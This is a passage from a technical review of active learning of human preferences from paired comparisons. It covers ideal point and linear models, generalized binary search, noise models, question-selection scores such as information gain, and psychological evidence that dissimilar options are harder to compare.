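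The same list would be much more useful in the ideal point model. The cuts are parallel but fall in different places, so a learner can find out which balance of detail and brevity the reader likes best.

A list can also contain too few trade-offs between features. If summaries score (2, 1), (4, 3), (6, 5) and (8, 7) on two features, each is better on both than the one before, so under constant error no pair helps a learner who already knows that the reader likes both features. In practice, only some of the pairs in a list have this problem. When two features are independent, one summary beats the other on both in half of randomly chosen pairs. If the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, as they might be when some writers are simply better than others, the figure is 86%. More features make the problem rarer. With ten independent features, one summary beats the other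 on all ten in only one pair in 512.

### Ruling out one possibility at a time

A list may also contain many different questions that are all badly unbalanced. Suppose 100 equally likely possibilities remain, and every question separates one of them from the other 99. A noiseless answer then provides only 0.08 bits at first, while the learner needs 6.6. Testing the possibilities one by one takes about 50 questions on average and 99 at worst. Seven questions would be enough if each split the remaining possibilities roughly in half.

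Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), gives a geometric example. A learner must find a line in the plane by asking whether points on a circle fall on its positive or negative side. One possible line leaves all the points on the positive side. Each of the others cuts off a slice containing a fraction ε of the points, and the slices don't overlap. Asking about a point in one slice reveals nothing about which of the other slices might be cut off, so every method needs a number of questions proportional to 1/ε. If each slice contains 1% of the points, there are 100 slices to check.

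In preference learning, the preference vector replaces the line, and the difference between two alternatives replaces the point. Cuts in the linear model pass through the origin, so the example needs a third feature, which here is accuracy. In this version, 100 summaries are spaced evenly around a circle whose axes are formality and humour. The learner compares each of them with a reference summary, which is at the centre of the circle and slightly less accurate than the rest. There are 100 possible readers, and each dislikes a different summary on the circle just enough to prefer the reference to that summary but not to any other. Each comparison with the reference therefore separates one reader from the other 99.

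Comparing the summaries with each other solves the problem. They are all equally accurate, so the reader chooses the one further from the disliked point. Comparing two neighbouring summaries splits the 100 readers in half, so a binary search identifies the reader in seven questions. A study that compares every new output with the same baseline may therefore miss most of what its set of outputs could reveal.

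Dasgupta fixes the problem in a similar way, by mixing in a small fraction τ of points from a second circle that every line in the example divides in half. The number of questions falls from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε). But the learner has to look through roughly 1/τ unlabelled points to find a useful one, so asking fewer questions requires a larger collection of points.

Without the repair, the readers who are hard to learn about are those who give the same answer almost every time. Other readers are easier. Suppose a reader prefers the reference to 30 consecutive summaries on the circle. After about four random questions, the learner will probably have seen both answers. It can then find the two ends of the stretch by binary search, using at most 13 more questions.

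The number of possibilities to check can grow very quickly with the number of features. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* considers questions at the corners of a d-dimensional cube, where each possible answer pattern may be positive at only one of the 2^d corners. Suppose summaries have ten features, each present or absent, and a reader prefers a summary to the reference only if all ten match the reader's taste. There are 1,024 combinations, so the first comparison with the reference provides 0.011 bits of information. Comparing summaries that differ in a single feature would reveal the reader's taste in ten questions.

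In the ideal point model, a list can require many questions even if the learner may compare any two items on it. Jamieson and Nowak place n items along a parabola, so that the second feature is the square of the first, and show that one of the cells has n − 1 sides. Each neighbouring cell differs from it in the answer to a single pair, so the learner has to ask about all n − 1 pairs to confirm that a reader is in that cell. With 101 items and 100 equally likely neighbouring cells, no question separates more than one of them from the rest, as in the earlier 0.08-bit case. Jamieson and Nowak consider such arrangements unrepresentative and therefore study how many questions a learner needs on average.

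### Counting the possible rankings

Having few features makes a ranking much easier to learn on average, because it rules out most rankings. There are 100! ways to order 100 items, so an arbitrary ranking contains about 525 bits. If readers follow the ideal point model with two features, the ranking contains about 24 bits.

To count the possible rankings, Jamieson and Nowak add the items one at a time. Let Q(n, d) be the number of rankings of n items with d features. The nth item forms a pair with each of the n − 1 earlier ones and so adds n − 1 new cuts. The old cuts divide each new one into Q(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and every piece splits an existing cell in two. This gives

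Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) × Q(n − 1, d − 1),

starting from one ranking when there is one item or no features. For 100 items and two features, the result is 12,092,026 rankings, or 23.5 bits.

For large n, the number of possible orderings is roughly n^(2d) / (2^d d!). The numerator alone gives 27 bits for this example, which is close enough for most purposes. With ten features, the exact count is about 100 bits. If the number of features is at least n − 1, every ordering is possible, so the model no longer narrows them down.

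A learner benefits from this only if it chooses its questions as it goes along. Each cell in the plane is bounded by at least two cuts, and the learner can't be sure of the ranking until it has asked about every cut that bounds the reader's cell. If it draws pairs at random, it needs at least 3,500 of the 4,950 to have an even chance of including two particular pairs.

Jamieson and Nowak's learner instead takes the items in random order and compares each new item with those it has already ranked. It asks a question only if the cut crosses the cell that contains the reader, because otherwise the earlier answers already imply the answer. After k items there are about k^(2d) cells, up to a constant, and a new cut crosses only about k^(2d−2) of them. When all rankings are equally likely, the chance that the learner has to ask is therefore proportional to 1/k². The new item has k possible comparisons,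 so it needs about 1/k questions on average, and the total over all n items grows in proportion to log n. Allowing for the number of features, d, the average total is at most a constant times d log n. In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 features, the learner never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum.

Jamieson and Nowak also tested an error-tolerant version of the method on real judgments. People had rated how similar 100 sounds were to one another, and the learner had to rank the sounds by their similarity to a given one. It couldn't get fresh answers by repeating a question, so when it was unsure about a pair, it compared both sounds with up to 15 others that might rank between them and took a vote. If a third sound does rank between the two, its comparisons favor the correct order on average, and if it doesn't, they favor neither order on average. The vote needs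 enough sounds that rank between the two, so it works worst for sounds close together in the ranking.

With two features, the learner queried 14.5% of the pairs, and its ranking disagreed with 31% of the human judgments. Much of this disagreement came from the two-feature map that Jamieson and Nowak had fitted to the ratings, which disagreed with 23% of the judgments. Adding a third feature reduced both disagreement rates by two percentage points and raised the share of pairs queried to 18.5%. Assuming few features greatly reduces the number of questions needed, but only some of people's judgments will fit the assumption.

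### Generalized binary search

*Generalized binary search* applies halving to any finite set of candidates, such as 100 possible preference vectors. The learner asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, then discards those that disagree with the answer. The method is greedy because finding the best sequence of questions is NP-complete and in practice takes too long for large problems. Its success depends on whether a reasonably even split exists at each step. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* gives two conditions that guarantee such a split.

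One condition concerns the *coherence* of the questions, which measures how one-sided the candidates' answers are. One answer counts as +1 and the other as −1. The learner draws questions at random, with probabilities chosen to bring the most one-sided candidate's average answer as close to zero as possible. The coherence c* is the absolute value of that average. It is zero if every candidate gives each answer equally often, and close to one if some candidate nearly always gives the same answer.

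Paired comparisons meet this condition automatically. If the learner shows a pair in random order and scores a choice of the first summary as +1 and the second as −1, every candidate averages zero.

The other condition concerns how gradually the learner can move between questions. Two questions are *k-neighbours* if their answers differ under at most k candidates. A problem is *k-neighborly* if the learner can get from any question to any other through a series of questions in which each is a k-neighbour of the next.

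Together, the conditions give a step-by-step version of the rotating cut. Suppose more of the remaining candidates rank the first summary in a pair above the second than the reverse. Swapping the two summaries reverses that majority. If the learner moves from the original question to the swapped one through k-neighbours, each step changes the difference between the two counts by at most 2k, and the difference has to change sign on the way. So at least one of the questions has counts that differ by no more than k.

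When k is small compared with the number of candidates left, this is almost a balanced cut. When few candidates are left, the learner can still eliminate at least one with each question. Combining the two cases, Nowak proves that N candidates require at most

log N / log(1/λ) questions, rounded up, where λ is the larger of (1 + c*)/2 and (k + 1)/(k + 2).

With zero coherence and 100 candidates, the limit is 12 questions for k = 1 and 53 for k = 10. In the linear model, if alternatives can be constructed as needed, k is 1 for any number of features, because rotating the vector of differences between the two alternatives changes the candidates' answers one at a time.

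In the circle of summaries, the condition fails if the learner may only compare summaries with the reference. On every question, 99 of the 100 readers then agree. Getting from a question to its swapped version requires a jump that changes 98 readers' answers, so k is 98. The limit from the formula is then 459 questions, which is worse than eliminating the readers one by one. If the learner instead compares the summaries with each other and ignores the reference, k falls to 2 and the limit to 17 questions. The actual number is seven, so the guarantee is loose even in this case, where it is useful.

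The same test works on a real list before anyone answers a question. The learner samples plausible preference vectors, links two questions if their answers differ under at most k of the vectors, and checks whether the links connect all the questions. Nowak points out that binary search can find the smallest k that connects them all, in time polynomial in the number of distinct questions.

A list can fail the test and still be good. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) gives examples where k grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of candidates and Nowak's limit is far higher than the number of questions needed. With 10,000 candidates and k = 100, the limit is 935 questions, but 14 balanced questions would be enough.

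When readers make mistakes, Nowak cautiously reweights the candidates instead of eliminating them, using a method like that of Burnashev and Zigangirov. For 1-neighborly problems, the chance of ending with the wrong candidate then falls exponentially with the number of questions. With 100 candidates, zero coherence and a 15% error rate, his bound guarantees 99% reliability after about 125 questions. The corresponding bound for repeating each question and taking a majority vote is 696 questions (12 questions asked 58 times each).

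Error rates may differ between questions as long as they all stay below some limit under 50%. The guarantee depends on that limit, so it is weak under Bradley–Terry noise. If the closest pair on the list differs by only 0.2 in value to the reader, the highest error rate is 45% and the guarantee rises from 125 questions to more than 7,000. The calculation assumes every question is as noisy as the closest pair, so a learner that could avoid near ties would need far fewer questions.

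## How far apart the two alternatives should be

Two pairs of summaries can make the same cut but get answers of very different reliability. Summaries A and B, scored (8, 4) and (4, 6), have the midpoint (6, 5). Summaries scored (6.2, 4.9) and (5.8, 5.1) have the same midpoint and differ in the same direction, so they make the same cut in the ideal point model, but they are only a tenth as far apart.

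The two questions are equally informative under constant error, but the wider pair is better under Bradley–Terry noise. For a reader whose ideal is (7, 5), the gap in squared distance is 8 for the wide pair and 0.8 for the narrow one. If the log-odds of a correct answer equal these gaps, the reader answers wrongly 0.03% of the time on the wide pair and 31% on the narrow one.

Under Bradley–Terry noise, the *diameter* of the set of alternatives, the distance between the two members furthest apart, therefore limits how fast one can learn. The slope of a question is twice the distance between its alternatives, so halving every distance in the set quadruples the number of questions needed. The set's width in each direction also matters. If summaries range over ten points of detail but only two of brevity, the learner needs about 25 times as many near-tie questions to locate the ideal brevity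 as precisely as the ideal detail.

### Three scalings

The advantage of wide pairs depends on an assumption about how reliability changes with separation. Canal and colleagues multiply the gap in squared distance by a number k, which may differ from pair to pair, and consider three rules for setting it, where s is the separation of the pair:

- *constant*: k = k₀ for every pair
- *normalized*: k = k₀ / 2s
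- *decaying*: k = k₀ e^(−2s)

The constant scaling is the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, which is different from assuming a constant error rate. If t is the distance from the reader's ideal to the cut, the gap in squared distance is 2st, so the log-odds of a correct answer for the three scalings are 2k₀st, k₀t and 2k₀st·e^(−2s) respectively.

The table shows what happens when the two summaries move apart from (6, 5) in the direction of A and B. The reader's ideal is again (7, 5), which is 0.89 points from the cut. For each scaling, k₀ makes the error rate 15% at a separation of one point.

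| Separation | Constant | Normalized | Decaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 15% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 15% | 9% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 3% | 15% | 38% |
| 4.5 (A and B) | 0.04% | 15% | 49.8% |
| 8 | under 0.001% | 15% | 50% |

With the constant scaling, the widest available pair is best, and with the normalized scaling, the separation makes no difference. With the decaying scaling, the best separation is half a point, because s·e^(−2s) peaks at s = ½. This optimum is the same for every reader and doesn't change as the learner becomes more certain, but the distance it represents depends on the units. If the learner scored the summaries out of 100 instead of 10, the best separation would still be half a point, which would be a tenth of the original distance.

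The random preference model gives the normalized scaling a natural interpretation. In this model, a reader's ideal point shifts at random between questions. If the shifts are the same size on average in every direction, the chance that one moves the ideal point across the cut and causes an error depends only on the distance from the point's average position to the cut. The only difference is that normally distributed shifts give a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

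Canal and colleagues also checked which scaling best fits human judgments. They used 958,479 comparisons from a set of 10,000 foods. In each comparison, someone judged which of two foods was more similar to a third, which served as the ideal point. They placed the foods in spaces of different dimensions and, assuming normally distributed noise, found which scaling made the judgments most likely in each space. The constant scaling fit best in 3 dimensions, the normalized scaling fit best in 4, 5, 7, 9 and 12, and the decaying scaling did not fit best in any of them.

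This is some evidence that separation matters less than the usual Bradley–Terry model implies, but it doesn't rule out an ideal separation. Only k₀ was adjustable, so the decaying scaling may have done worse because its ideal separation, fixed at half a unit, was wrong for those maps. In addition, the positions of the foods came from the same judgments, and people may judge similarity differently from how they choose dinner.

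### Noise that grows with distance from the ideal

Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people give unreliable answers when two items are nearly identical or so different that they have little in common to compare. Their *confidence-aware model* is meant to capture both problems without fixing the best separation in advance.

In this model, the reader estimates the squared distance from the ideal to each summary and picks the summary with the smaller estimate. Each estimate has a random error whose standard deviation is a fixed fraction, σ₀, of the true squared distance. The reader therefore judges summaries close to the ideal precisely and distant ones only roughly. If the squared distances are x for the first summary and y for the second, then

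P(first chosen) = Φ((y − x) / (σ₀√(x² + y²))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the noise. The examples here use the logistic curve.

To see why a moderate separation is best, let r be half the separation and δ the distance from the reader's ideal to the midpoint of the pair. The squared distances are δ² + r² − 2rt and δ² + r² + 2rt. Substituting them into the formula and dividing the top and bottom by r gives

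4t / (σ₀√(2(r + δ²/r)² + 8t²)).

The separation appears only in r + δ²/r, which is smallest when r = δ. Moving the summaries apart increases the gap between them in proportion to r, but once they are far from the reader, the noise grows in proportion to r². The question is therefore clearest when each summary is as far from the midpoint as the reader is.

The reader with ideal (7, 5) is one point from the midpoint, so the best separation is two points. If σ₀ is 0.47, which again gives a 15% error rate at a separation of one point, the reader errs 12% of the time at the best separation, 16% of the time for A and B, and 24% of the time at separations of 0.5 and 8 points.

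δ is unknown, but the learner can estimate its typical size. If the midpoint is at the posterior mean, the average of δ² is the posterior variance summed over all features. Nadagouda and colleagues show that the best half-separation is approximately the square root of this sum. They get this result by replacing the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, so they use it only as the starting point for a numerical search. The search is needed because the approximation leaves out σ₀, which they found affects the best separation.

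#### No near ties close to the ideal

The model's predictions depend only on the ratio of the two squared distances. If a reader picks the worse of two summaries 18% of the time when they are one and two points from the ideal, the model predicts the same error rate when they are 0.01 and 0.02 points from it, even though few people could tell those two apart.

This lets the learner bring the two summaries closer together in proportion as the posterior shrinks, without reducing the information gain. With one feature, a normal posterior and σ₀ of 0.47, a half-separation of one standard deviation yields about 0.38 bits, however narrow the posterior is. If the posterior keeps roughly the same shape, the error falls exponentially, as it does under constant error, and the learner avoids the slowdown that Bradley–Terry noise causes near ties.

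That seems too optimistic for real readers, who find nearly identical items hard to compare. Adding a small fixed amount of noise to each judged distance would correct this. The slow rate would then return once the learner's uncertainty became small enough for the fixed noise to dominate.

### Building the pair

A learner could calculate the information gain of every available pair, but a thousand summaries form nearly half a million pairs. Nadagouda and colleagues avoid this search with a method called *Info-Synth*, which builds a good pair directly:

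1. Draw samples from the posterior and calculate their mean and covariance.
2. Put the midpoint of the pair at the mean, which makes both answers equally likely if the posterior is normal.
3. Separate the two items along the direction in which the posterior is widest.
4. Search for the separation that makes the answer least uncertain for a reader whose preference vector is known, averaged over the samples.

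The paper's main text correctly describes the last step as minimising this uncertainty. The appendix describes it as maximising the uncertainty, which must be a misprint, since that would choose the least reliable question.

Suppose the learner's best guess for a reader's ideal is 6 for detail and 5 for brevity, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 points and no correlation. The total variance is 5, so the approximate half-separation is 2.24 points. Info-Synth would start its search from summaries scored (8.24, 5) and (3.76, 5). These have the same brevity, so comparing them tests only the reader's ideal level of detail.

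The number of features also affects the separation. With 128 features and a standard deviation of 0.1 on each, the approximate separation is 2.3 points, over 20 times the uncertainty in any one feature. The pair tests only one direction, but the reader's distance from the midpoint includes the uncertainty in all 128 features. Under this model, adding features therefore makes questions harder to answer, unless σ₀ is smaller.

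#### Finding a similar pair in a dataset

If the learner can't write new summaries, it has to find a pair in its collection that resembles the one it built. If it replaces each summary with its nearest neighbour, and one neighbour is too brief while the other isn't brief enough, the new pair tests a mixture of detail and brevity instead of detail alone.

Nadagouda and colleagues propose two methods that consider both summaries together. *Pair M-dist* approximates how much information the learner loses when it moves away from the best pair. Near a maximum, the loss is about

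½ Δᵀ M Δ,

where Δ lists the changes to all the features of both items and M measures how sharply the information gain curves in each direction. The learner keeps the fraction of pairs with the smallest estimated loss, then calculates the exact information gain for those pairs only. Some changes cost more than others of the same size, and M takes this into account. But two items with 128 features each require a 256-by-256 matrix, which is expensive to compute after every answer.

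*Pair Opt-dist* is a method for such cases that needs less computation. It scores each pair using two penalties. The first increases with the distance between the pair's midpoint and the posterior mean, and weights deviations more heavily on features where the posterior is already narrow. The second increases as the difference between the two items departs from the difference that Info-Synth chose. Nadagouda and colleagues rescale the second penalty to match the first and then multiply it by 0.1, because requiring the exact separation might leave too few pairs. The initial filter therefore gives much more weight to the midpoint than to how far apart the items are.

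### How well the method worked

Nadagouda and colleagues began with simulated people and items. They drew each person's ideal point at random from a cube with sides of length 2 and the items from a cube with sides of length 8, asked each person 100 questions, and averaged the results over five people. With four features, Info-Synth estimated the ideal point more accurately than random pairs did. It also beat an earlier method for constructing questions when σ₀ was 0.1, but performed similarly to it when σ₀ was 0.001. The earlier method assumes a different noise model, so the comparison favours Info-Synth.

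Even a person with a σ₀ of 0.1 would err less than once in a thousand questions when choosing between an item one point from their ideal and an item two points from it. These simulations therefore provide little evidence about readers who err 15% of the time on such pairs.

With ten features and a fixed list, Pair M-dist was as accurate as a search that calculated the information gain of candidate pairs directly, and took less time. A method that considered several neighbours of each item did equally well with 500 items, but with 100 items it stopped improving after a while, possibly because good substitutes for both items in a pair are harder to find in a short list.

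The text experiment used people's existing choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The main results come from one person's 1,874 choices, and two others had made 1,010 and 837. Each question had to compare two summaries of the same post, so the learner couldn't choose them separately. Pair Opt-dist predicted preferences about as accurately as the direct search and selected each question much faster. Keeping 20% of the pairs after the initial filter instead of 60% saved more time but required slightly more questions to reach the same accuracy.

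In the robot experiment, the learner tuned three settings that control how strongly a simulated wheeled robot corrects errors in its position and heading. Each question compared the paths that two combinations of settings produced. The robot followed four different curves, and some runs started one unit to the side of the curve or facing 45 degrees in the wrong direction. In every experiment, the settings learned with Info-Synth kept the robot at least as close to the curve as those learned with the other methods. A search over candidate settings sometimes came close to Info-Synth, and random questions did worst.

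A computer program answered the robot questions. It chose the path with the smaller tracking error more reliably as the difference in error grew, and its answers didn't become less reliable when the paths were very different. The result suggests that a moderate separation can work even when the answers don't follow the confidence-aware model, but it isn't evidence that people find distant pairs harder. The Reddit experiment used human answers, but it compared ways of choosing questions rather than noise models.

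### Equally good but harder to compare

Psychologists and economists have tested more directly whether dissimilar options are harder to compare. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo in which prison inmates in Michigan picked the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and participants comparing them chose each half the time. A third rectangle was slightly larger than both. Participants correctly chose it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape but only 67% of the time against the other, even though the difference in area was the same.

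Choices between gambles show the same pattern. In a 2012 experiment with 21 students, Soltani, De Martino and Camerer adjusted a safer gamble and a riskier one until each student was about equally likely to choose either. They then introduced a gamble that was slightly better than the safer one in every respect. Students chose it over the safer gamble 95% of the time, but over the riskier one only 78% of the time. When the new gamble was instead slightly worse than the safer one, students chose the safer gamble over it 96% of the time, but chose the riskier one over it only 67% of the time.

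He and Natenzon explain such results with the *moderate utility model*,

P(i chosen over j) = F((value of i − value of j) / d(i, j)),

where F is an increasing function and d measures how different the options are. For a given difference in value, more dissimilar options push the choice towards a coin toss. The measure d must be a *metric*, so the distance from i to k can't exceed the distance from i to j plus the distance from j to k.

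He and Natenzon prove that choices fit this model exactly when they satisfy *moderate transitivity*. Suppose someone chooses i over j 60% of the time and j over k 80% of the time. Moderate transitivity requires them to choose i over k more than 60% of the time. *Strong transitivity* requires more than 80%, the larger of the two figures. The choices between rectangles and between gambles violate strong transitivity but not moderate transitivity, and He and Natenzon cite a review that finds the same in most other experiments.

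#### The difficulty of trade-offs

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a measure of dissimilarity for options with several features. They divide the absolute difference in total value by the sum of the absolute differences in value on each feature. The result is 1 when one option is at least as good on every feature and close to 0 when large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel out.

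In one of their examples, each feature has a weight of 1 and the options score (10, 7, 9) and (3, 15, 5). The first option is better by 3 in total, but the features differ by 7, 8 and 4, which add up to 19, so the ratio is 3/19, or about 0.16. Replacing the first option with (3, 14, 9) keeps the total advantage at 3, but the features differ by 0, 1 and 4, so the ratio rises to 3/5, or 0.6. The second comparison should be easier because the person has less to add up.

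Shubatt and Yang tested this idea on choices between products with several features, between gambles, and between payments at different dates. People who faced the same problem more than once were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently when the trade-offs were hardest than when they were easiest. They also took longer on problems with harder trade-offs and felt less sure of their answers. The model explained 70% of the predictable variation in choices between products and over 90% for gambles and delayed payments. Closeness in value and differences between people didn't fully account for the pattern.

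### Does the evidence support an ideal separation?

These experiments support the idea that dissimilarity can make a comparison harder when the difference in value stays the same. But moving two alternatives apart along the same normal increases both their dissimilarity and their difference in value, so the experiments don't imply that a moderate separation is best.

In Shubatt and Yang's model, the two effects cancel. For a reader who weights detail and brevity equally, the ratio for A and B is one third, and it stays at one third if both differences shrink to a tenth of their size. The model therefore predicts the same error rate for both pairs, as the random preference model does.

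Moderate transitivity makes an ideal separation even harder to justify if the noise depends only on how far apart the alternatives are. Doubling the separation along the same normal doubles the gap in value. Because d is a metric, it can at most double, so comparing the wider pair can't be less reliable.

The decaying scaling breaks this rule. Suppose three summaries are one, two and three points from a reader's ideal in the same direction. With k₀ as in the table, the reader chooses the closest summary over the middle one 95% of the time and the middle one over the furthest 99% of the time, but chooses the closest over the furthest only 74% of the time. The normalized scaling satisfies moderate transitivity and can still explain violations of strong transitivity, which is another reason to prefer it.

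The confidence-aware model has the opposite problem. Its noise depends on how far each item is from the reader's ideal, but not separately on the distance between the items. Only the ratio of the two squared distances matters, so if we give each item a value equal to minus the logarithm of its squared distance from the ideal, the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between these values. Any model of this form satisfies strong transitivity, so if a reader chooses two items equally often when they are paired, a third item must do equally well against both. The confidence-aware model therefore can't produce a pattern like the 85% and 67% in the rectangle experiment for a person with a fixed ideal point.

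The evidence therefore supports the concern behind the model more than it supports the formula. People may still judge items far from their ideal less precisely, and both effects could be present at once.

An experiment could separate the two noise models by varying how similar the two summaries are while keeping each summary's distance from the ideal fixed. For a reader with ideal (7, 5), a summary scored (8, 5) is one point from the ideal, and summaries scored (9, 5) and (5, 5) are both two points from it. The confidence-aware model predicts that the reader will wrongly reject (8, 5) 18% of the time against either. The normalized scaling, with k₀ as in the table, predicts 5% against (9, 5), which is similar to (8, 5), and 27% against (5, 5), which is on the other side of the ideal. An easier first step would be to fit both models to some of the Reddit reader's 1,874 choices and see which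 better predicts the rest.

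## Choosing the next question

A learner with thousands of pairs to choose from needs a quick way to score them. Info-Synth avoids most of the scoring because it builds a pair directly, but many other algorithms use the following loop:

1. Draw samples from the posterior, perhaps a thousand plausible preference vectors.
2. Take a random subset of the available pairs and score each one.
3. Ask the person about the pair with the highest score.
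4. Update the posterior with the answer and start again.

After the last question, the average of the samples is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Canal and colleagues use this loop on their map of 10,000 foods, which form about 50 million pairs. At each step they score about 50,000 pairs, roughly one in a thousand.

How hard it is to draw the samples depends on the noise model. Under Bradley–Terry noise, each answer multiplies the posterior by a logistic curve, which is *log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm never bends upwards. Products of log-concave functions are also log-concave. A normal prior and a uniform prior over a cube are both log-concave, so starting from either one, the posterior always has a single peak, and standard sampling methods handle it well.

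Under constant error, the posterior can have more than one peak. If one answer suggests that a reader's ideal level of detail is below 3 and another suggests that it is above 7, the posterior has a peak on each side and a dip between them. Pallone and colleagues use a *hit-and-run* sampler, which picks a random direction from the current point and draws the next point from the posterior along the line in that direction. The earlier questions cut this line into segments, and each answer only raises or lowers the weight of whole segments, so each draw is easy.

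### Information gain and volume removal

To estimate the information gain of a pair, the learner calculates the probability that each sampled reader would choose the first summary. It then takes the entropy of the average probability and subtracts the average of the entropies of the individual probabilities. If four sampled readers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the gain is 0.40 bits. If all four have a probability of 0.5, the average is the same but the gain is zero.

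*Volume removal* gives these two pairs the same score. An answer of "A" multiplies the probability of each preference vector by its own p, so before rescaling it removes a share of the posterior equal to one minus the average p. An answer of "B" removes a share equal to the average p. The score is the smaller of these two shares, and the learner picks the pair with the highest score. The highest possible score occurs when the average p is 0.5.

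Two identical summaries therefore get the highest possible score. Every reader chooses each of them half the time, so the answer leaves the posterior unchanged and the question is wasted. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the uncertainty that comes from the reader's own inconsistency, so an identical pair scores zero. The flaw matters only when errors depend on value. Under constant error, the uncertainty from inconsistency is the same for every pair of distinct summaries, so the two scores rank those pairs in the same order.

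### Two approximations

Canal and colleagues designed two scores that approximate information gain in the ideal point model. Their *equiprobable, max-variance* score favours pairs that both answers are equally likely to win and whose cut crosses the posterior where it is widest:

k√(aᵀΣa) − λ|p̂ − ½|.

Here a is twice the difference between the two feature vectors, Σ is the posterior covariance, p̂ is the average of p over the samples, and λ sets the penalty for an unbalanced pair. The first term, which we call s, is the spread of the log-odds across the posterior, and it is zero for two identical summaries.

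A large spread guarantees a useful answer if the posterior is log-concave. The density of the log-odds then never exceeds 1/s, so the probability that they lie within cs/2 of zero is at most c, for any c between 0 and 1. In the remaining cases, the reader answers at least as reliably as someone with log-odds of cs/2. For a balanced question, this gives

gain ≥ (1 − c) × (1 − h(f(cs/2))),

where f is the logistic function. At a spread of 10, the best choice of c guarantees 0.31 bits. A normal posterior with that spread actually gives 0.81 bits, so the guarantee is rather pessimistic.

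This score takes about as long to compute as information gain, because the learner has to calculate p̂ from all the samples for every pair. The *mean-cut, max-variance* score replaces the penalty on p̂ with a penalty on the distance between the cut and the posterior mean. The learner calculates the mean and covariance once per question and reuses them for every pair. With four features, 1,000 samples and 50,000 pairs, computing information gain takes on the order of 200 million operations, and computing the mean-cut score takes fewer than a million. Minimising the expected squared error directly would take far longer than either, because the learner would need new samples for both possible answers to each pair.

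The assumed noise also affects which pair scores highest. Suppose the posterior for a reader's ideal is centred on 6 for detail and 5 for brevity, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Summaries A and B, scored (8, 4) and (4, 6), have their midpoint at the mean, and so does a second pair, scored (8, 5) and (4, 5). With the constant scaling, A and B have the larger spread, 16.5k₀ against 16k₀. With the normalized scaling, which removes the advantage of being further apart, the second pair has the larger spread, 2.0k₀ against 1.84k₀.

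#### How uneven a cut through the mean can be

A distribution can have more probability on one side of its mean than on the other. In an exponential distribution, about 63% of the probability lies below the mean and 37%, or 1/e, lies above it. No log-concave distribution, in any number of dimensions, is more lopsided, so a cut through the mean of a log-concave posterior always leaves at least 1/e of the probability on each side.

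If the reader never errs, even this worst case yields 0.95 bits, a loss of only 5%. With value-dependent noise, Canal and colleagues guarantee a gain of at least

h(1/e − ln 2/s) − 4.75/s.

This approaches 0.95 bits as the spread grows, but it is positive only when the spread exceeds about 6. It therefore gives no guarantee for the near ties that a learner selects once it has estimated the reader's preferences accurately.

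Under constant error, the posterior may not be log-concave, so the 1/e rule can fail. Suppose early mistakes have left 90% of the probability close to an ideal of 4 points of detail and 10% close to 10 points. The mean is 4.6, and a cut there separates the 10% from the rest. With a 15% error rate, this question yields 0.15 bits of information, while one that splits the probability evenly yields 0.39. A learner that assumes constant error should therefore measure how the cut divides its samples instead of relying on the mean.

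### What the error bounds guarantee

Canal and colleagues connect information to squared error through the volume of the posterior, which they define as the determinant of its covariance matrix. For log-concave posteriors, low entropy and low volume imply each other. Low squared error implies low volume, but neither low volume nor low entropy implies low squared error.

For a cube with sides of length one, the lower bound on mean squared error mentioned earlier is, after n questions,

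(d / 2πe) × 2^(−2n/d).

With four features and 20 questions, the lower bound is 0.00023. This allows a full bit per answer, so it is far too low for a noisy reader. If the reader has a 15% chance of error on every pair, each answer provides at most 0.39 bits, and the same proof gives a minimum of 0.016, nearly 70 times as high.

Their upper bound for the equiprobable score, which contains the penalty for noisy answers described earlier, has very large constants. Suppose there are four features, the learner wants to reduce the standard deviation in each from 0.29 to 0.1, and the log-odds change by 10 per unit of distance from the cut. The lower bound is then just over five questions, and the explicit upper bound is about a million. A rough calculation from the information gains tabulated earlier suggests that about 25 would be enough. The upper bound shows how noise affects the number of questions,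 but it is too loose for planning how many to ask.

### Simulated choices between foods

Canal and colleagues compared the scores by simulating people with randomly chosen ideal points on their food map. In the main experiments, the map had four features and each person answered 80 questions, with 50 runs per method. They also tested random pairs, the method from *As you like it*, and a version of Jamieson and Nowak's ranking method that repeats each question and takes a majority vote. The two older methods ignore noise when choosing which pair to show.

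When the learner knew the noise model, choosing questions by information gain or by either of its two approximations worked about equally well. All three estimated the ideal points much more accurately than the other methods, and they were also better at ranking 15 randomly chosen foods by distance from the ideal. Random pairs came next, ahead of both older methods. With random pairs, the learner still used the noise model to estimate the ideal point, which apparently helped more than choosing questions carefully without a noise model.

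Canal and colleagues then gave the learners the wrong noise model. In one test, the simulated people answered with normally distributed noise and the normalized scaling, while the learners assumed logistic noise and the decaying scaling. Errors were larger overall, but the methods ranked in the same order.

That is encouraging, but normal and logistic curves are very similar. Using the wrong scaling is a more serious mistake, although in both models a reader close to the cut still answers almost at random. The experiment didn't include a learner whose noise model has the same error rate on near ties as on easy questions.

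### Assuming constant error for a value-dependent reader

Such a learner can become very confident after a few answers that are almost coin tosses. Suppose it knows that a reader's weight on brevity is 1 and considers four weights on detail equally likely. It offers summaries scored (6, 5) and (5, 6) for detail and brevity, and the reader picks the more detailed one. The table compares the update under constant error with the correct update for a Bradley–Terry reader:

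| Weight on detail | Before the answer | After, assuming 15% errors | After, assuming Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25% | 7.5% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 7.5% | 24% |
| 1.1 | 25% | 42.5% | 26% |
| 1.2 | 25% | 42.5% | 27% |

The learner that assumes constant error now assigns an 85% probability to the weight on detail being above 1. The correct probability is 54%, because the two summaries differ in value by at most 0.2 for any of these readers.

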